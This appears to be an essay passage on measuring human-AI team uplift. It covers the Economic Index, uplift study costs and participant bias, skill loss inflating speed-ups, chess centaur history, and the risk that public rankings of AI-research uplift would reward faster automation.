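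Anthropic's Economic Index tracks how people use the company's models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the 2026 edition classed 52% of tasks as augmenting the user, up from 47% in 2025. It also reports the longest tasks that users complete with the AI. This is a kind of time horizon for the user and model as a team, since users choose suitable tasks and correct the model as they go.

The index comes closest to ordinary work, but a higher share of augmentation doesn't mean people are getting more help. Someone who has to explain a request four times is working more closely with the AI than someone who gets a perfect answer at once. The share can also change when different customers sign up. If the index became a headline metric, a lab could raise its score by making its model need more supervision.

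### Labs with a collaborative aim

Metrics don't fully determine what labs set out to build. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Although outsiders mostly rewarded autonomy, the company announced that it wanted to build AI systems that work with people instead of focusing only on fully autonomous ones. It also promised to look at the value its systems create in the real world and not just optimise existing metrics.

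Its first product, Tinker, came out in October 2025 and lets researchers customize openly available models. A customer can use it to train an autonomous agent as easily as a collaborative assistant, so Tinker's sales wouldn't show whether the company was achieving its aim.

A new lab with a strong autonomous agent can show this within days on a benchmark that investors already know. But a lab whose model is a strong collaborator has to run its own study, persuade people that it was fair, and probably wait for rivals to take part before anyone can compare the scores.

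### Cost and the choice of participants

Team evaluations can be slow and expensive because they need human participants. Kulveit and colleagues argue that only systems near release need real participants, and that researchers could share platforms and recruitment. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a fresh set of about 50 tasks every few months and estimates a cost of around $10,000 per new model.

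A lab could easily afford that, but 50 tasks would give only a coarse ranking. With the variation in METR's first trial, 50 tasks per model would reliably show a difference only if people worked about 1.4 times as fast with one model as with another. That would separate Model A from Model B in the earlier example, with speed-ups of 1.5 and 2.3, but would not rank two similar models.

Simulated people are cheaper than real users, but Kulveit and colleagues accept that simulations probably don't reproduce users' fatigue, emotions or variety, and would use them only for early screening. That limit seems wise, since the chess engines did well partly because they were so closely tailored to their simulated partner.

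Labs could also inflate their results by choosing weak participants. Riedl and Weidmann found that the people who did worst alone gained the most from AI, so a lab that recruited beginners could report a larger uplift with the same model. Publishing the solo scores, as the Stanford group recommends, would reveal this. It would be better still for an independent evaluator to randomly assign people from one pool to different labs' models. A weak pool would then affect every lab, though it might still favour models that suit beginners.

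### When dependence looks like a benefit

Uplift can rise because people have got worse at working without AI. Suppose someone needs 60 minutes to do a task alone and 30 with AI, a twofold speed-up. A year later they are out of practice and need 90 minutes alone, but still 30 with AI. The speed-up is now threefold, although the task takes just as long with AI as before and the person has lost some skill.

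Kulveit and colleagues propose testing people without AI before and after a period of using it, which would catch this. Evaluators could also keep the original 60 minutes as the baseline. Neither fix helps much if the harm takes years to appear, because most experiments last hours or weeks.

Some dependence is harmless. Few people mind that calculators have made them slower at long division. A radiologist who can no longer notice when the AI is wrong is a bigger problem, because the hospital relies on the radiologist to catch its errors. An evaluator would have to decide which skills people need to keep, and can't do that from a single speed-up figure.

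### The human role in chess teams

Chess has tested human–computer teams for longer than any other field. In 1998 Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player could consult an engine. In later "freestyle" tournaments, teams could combine several people and engines. Ciancarini and Pareschi recount Kasparov's view that skill at managing engines could make up for being a weaker chess player. His best-known example is a 2005 tournament won by two amateurs who used three computers.

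Engines then became much stronger. Krakowski and colleagues (2023), whom Ciancarini and Pareschi cite, found that once players had good engines, ordinary chess skill predicted who won less well, and skill at choosing and tuning the engines mattered more. When an engine's move is already better than any the person could find, a person who changes it is much more likely to make it worse than better.

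If other work follows the same path, team evaluations will measure a shrinking human contribution. *Cyborg evals*, a forum post, suggests using them to forecast full automation of a task, which is close once a model alone does as well as the same model with a person.

Kulveit and colleagues can reply that some of their measures, such as learning and a sense of control, matter even if the person adds nothing to the result, and people do still play and watch ordinary chess. But in most jobs employers pay for the result, so they would have less reason to keep a person involved. A better reply is that chess has fixed rules and an agreed goal, whereas a manager, client or patient often has to explain what they want and sometimes changes their mind. Team metrics should therefore stay useful for longer where the goal is unclear, which is also where solo benchmarks are weakest.

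### Uplift in AI research

Rewarding uplift could also speed up the automation that supporters of the metric want to avoid. AI researchers are among the people a lab can most easily help and study. If outsiders ranked labs by how much their models sped up AI research, labs would compete to build better research agents, and those agents would help produce more autonomous successors. Anthropic's safety policy uses faster AI research as a danger threshold, so the ranking would reward labs for a result that the policy treats as a warning.

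Records of collaboration could have a similar effect. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to publish detailed logs of people working with AI, so that others can study what makes teams succeed. But the logs would also show where people stepped in and what they did. Yi and colleagues describe their freelancers' feedback as training data for future agents, which could learn to work without further feedback.

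Evaluators could reduce these risks by leaving AI research out of public uplift rankings and reporting it only as a safety measure. They could rank labs on teaching, medicine or office work instead, and keep the logs private. Labs could still measure their own researchers and record their own users, but they would not get an extra public reward for speeding up AI research.
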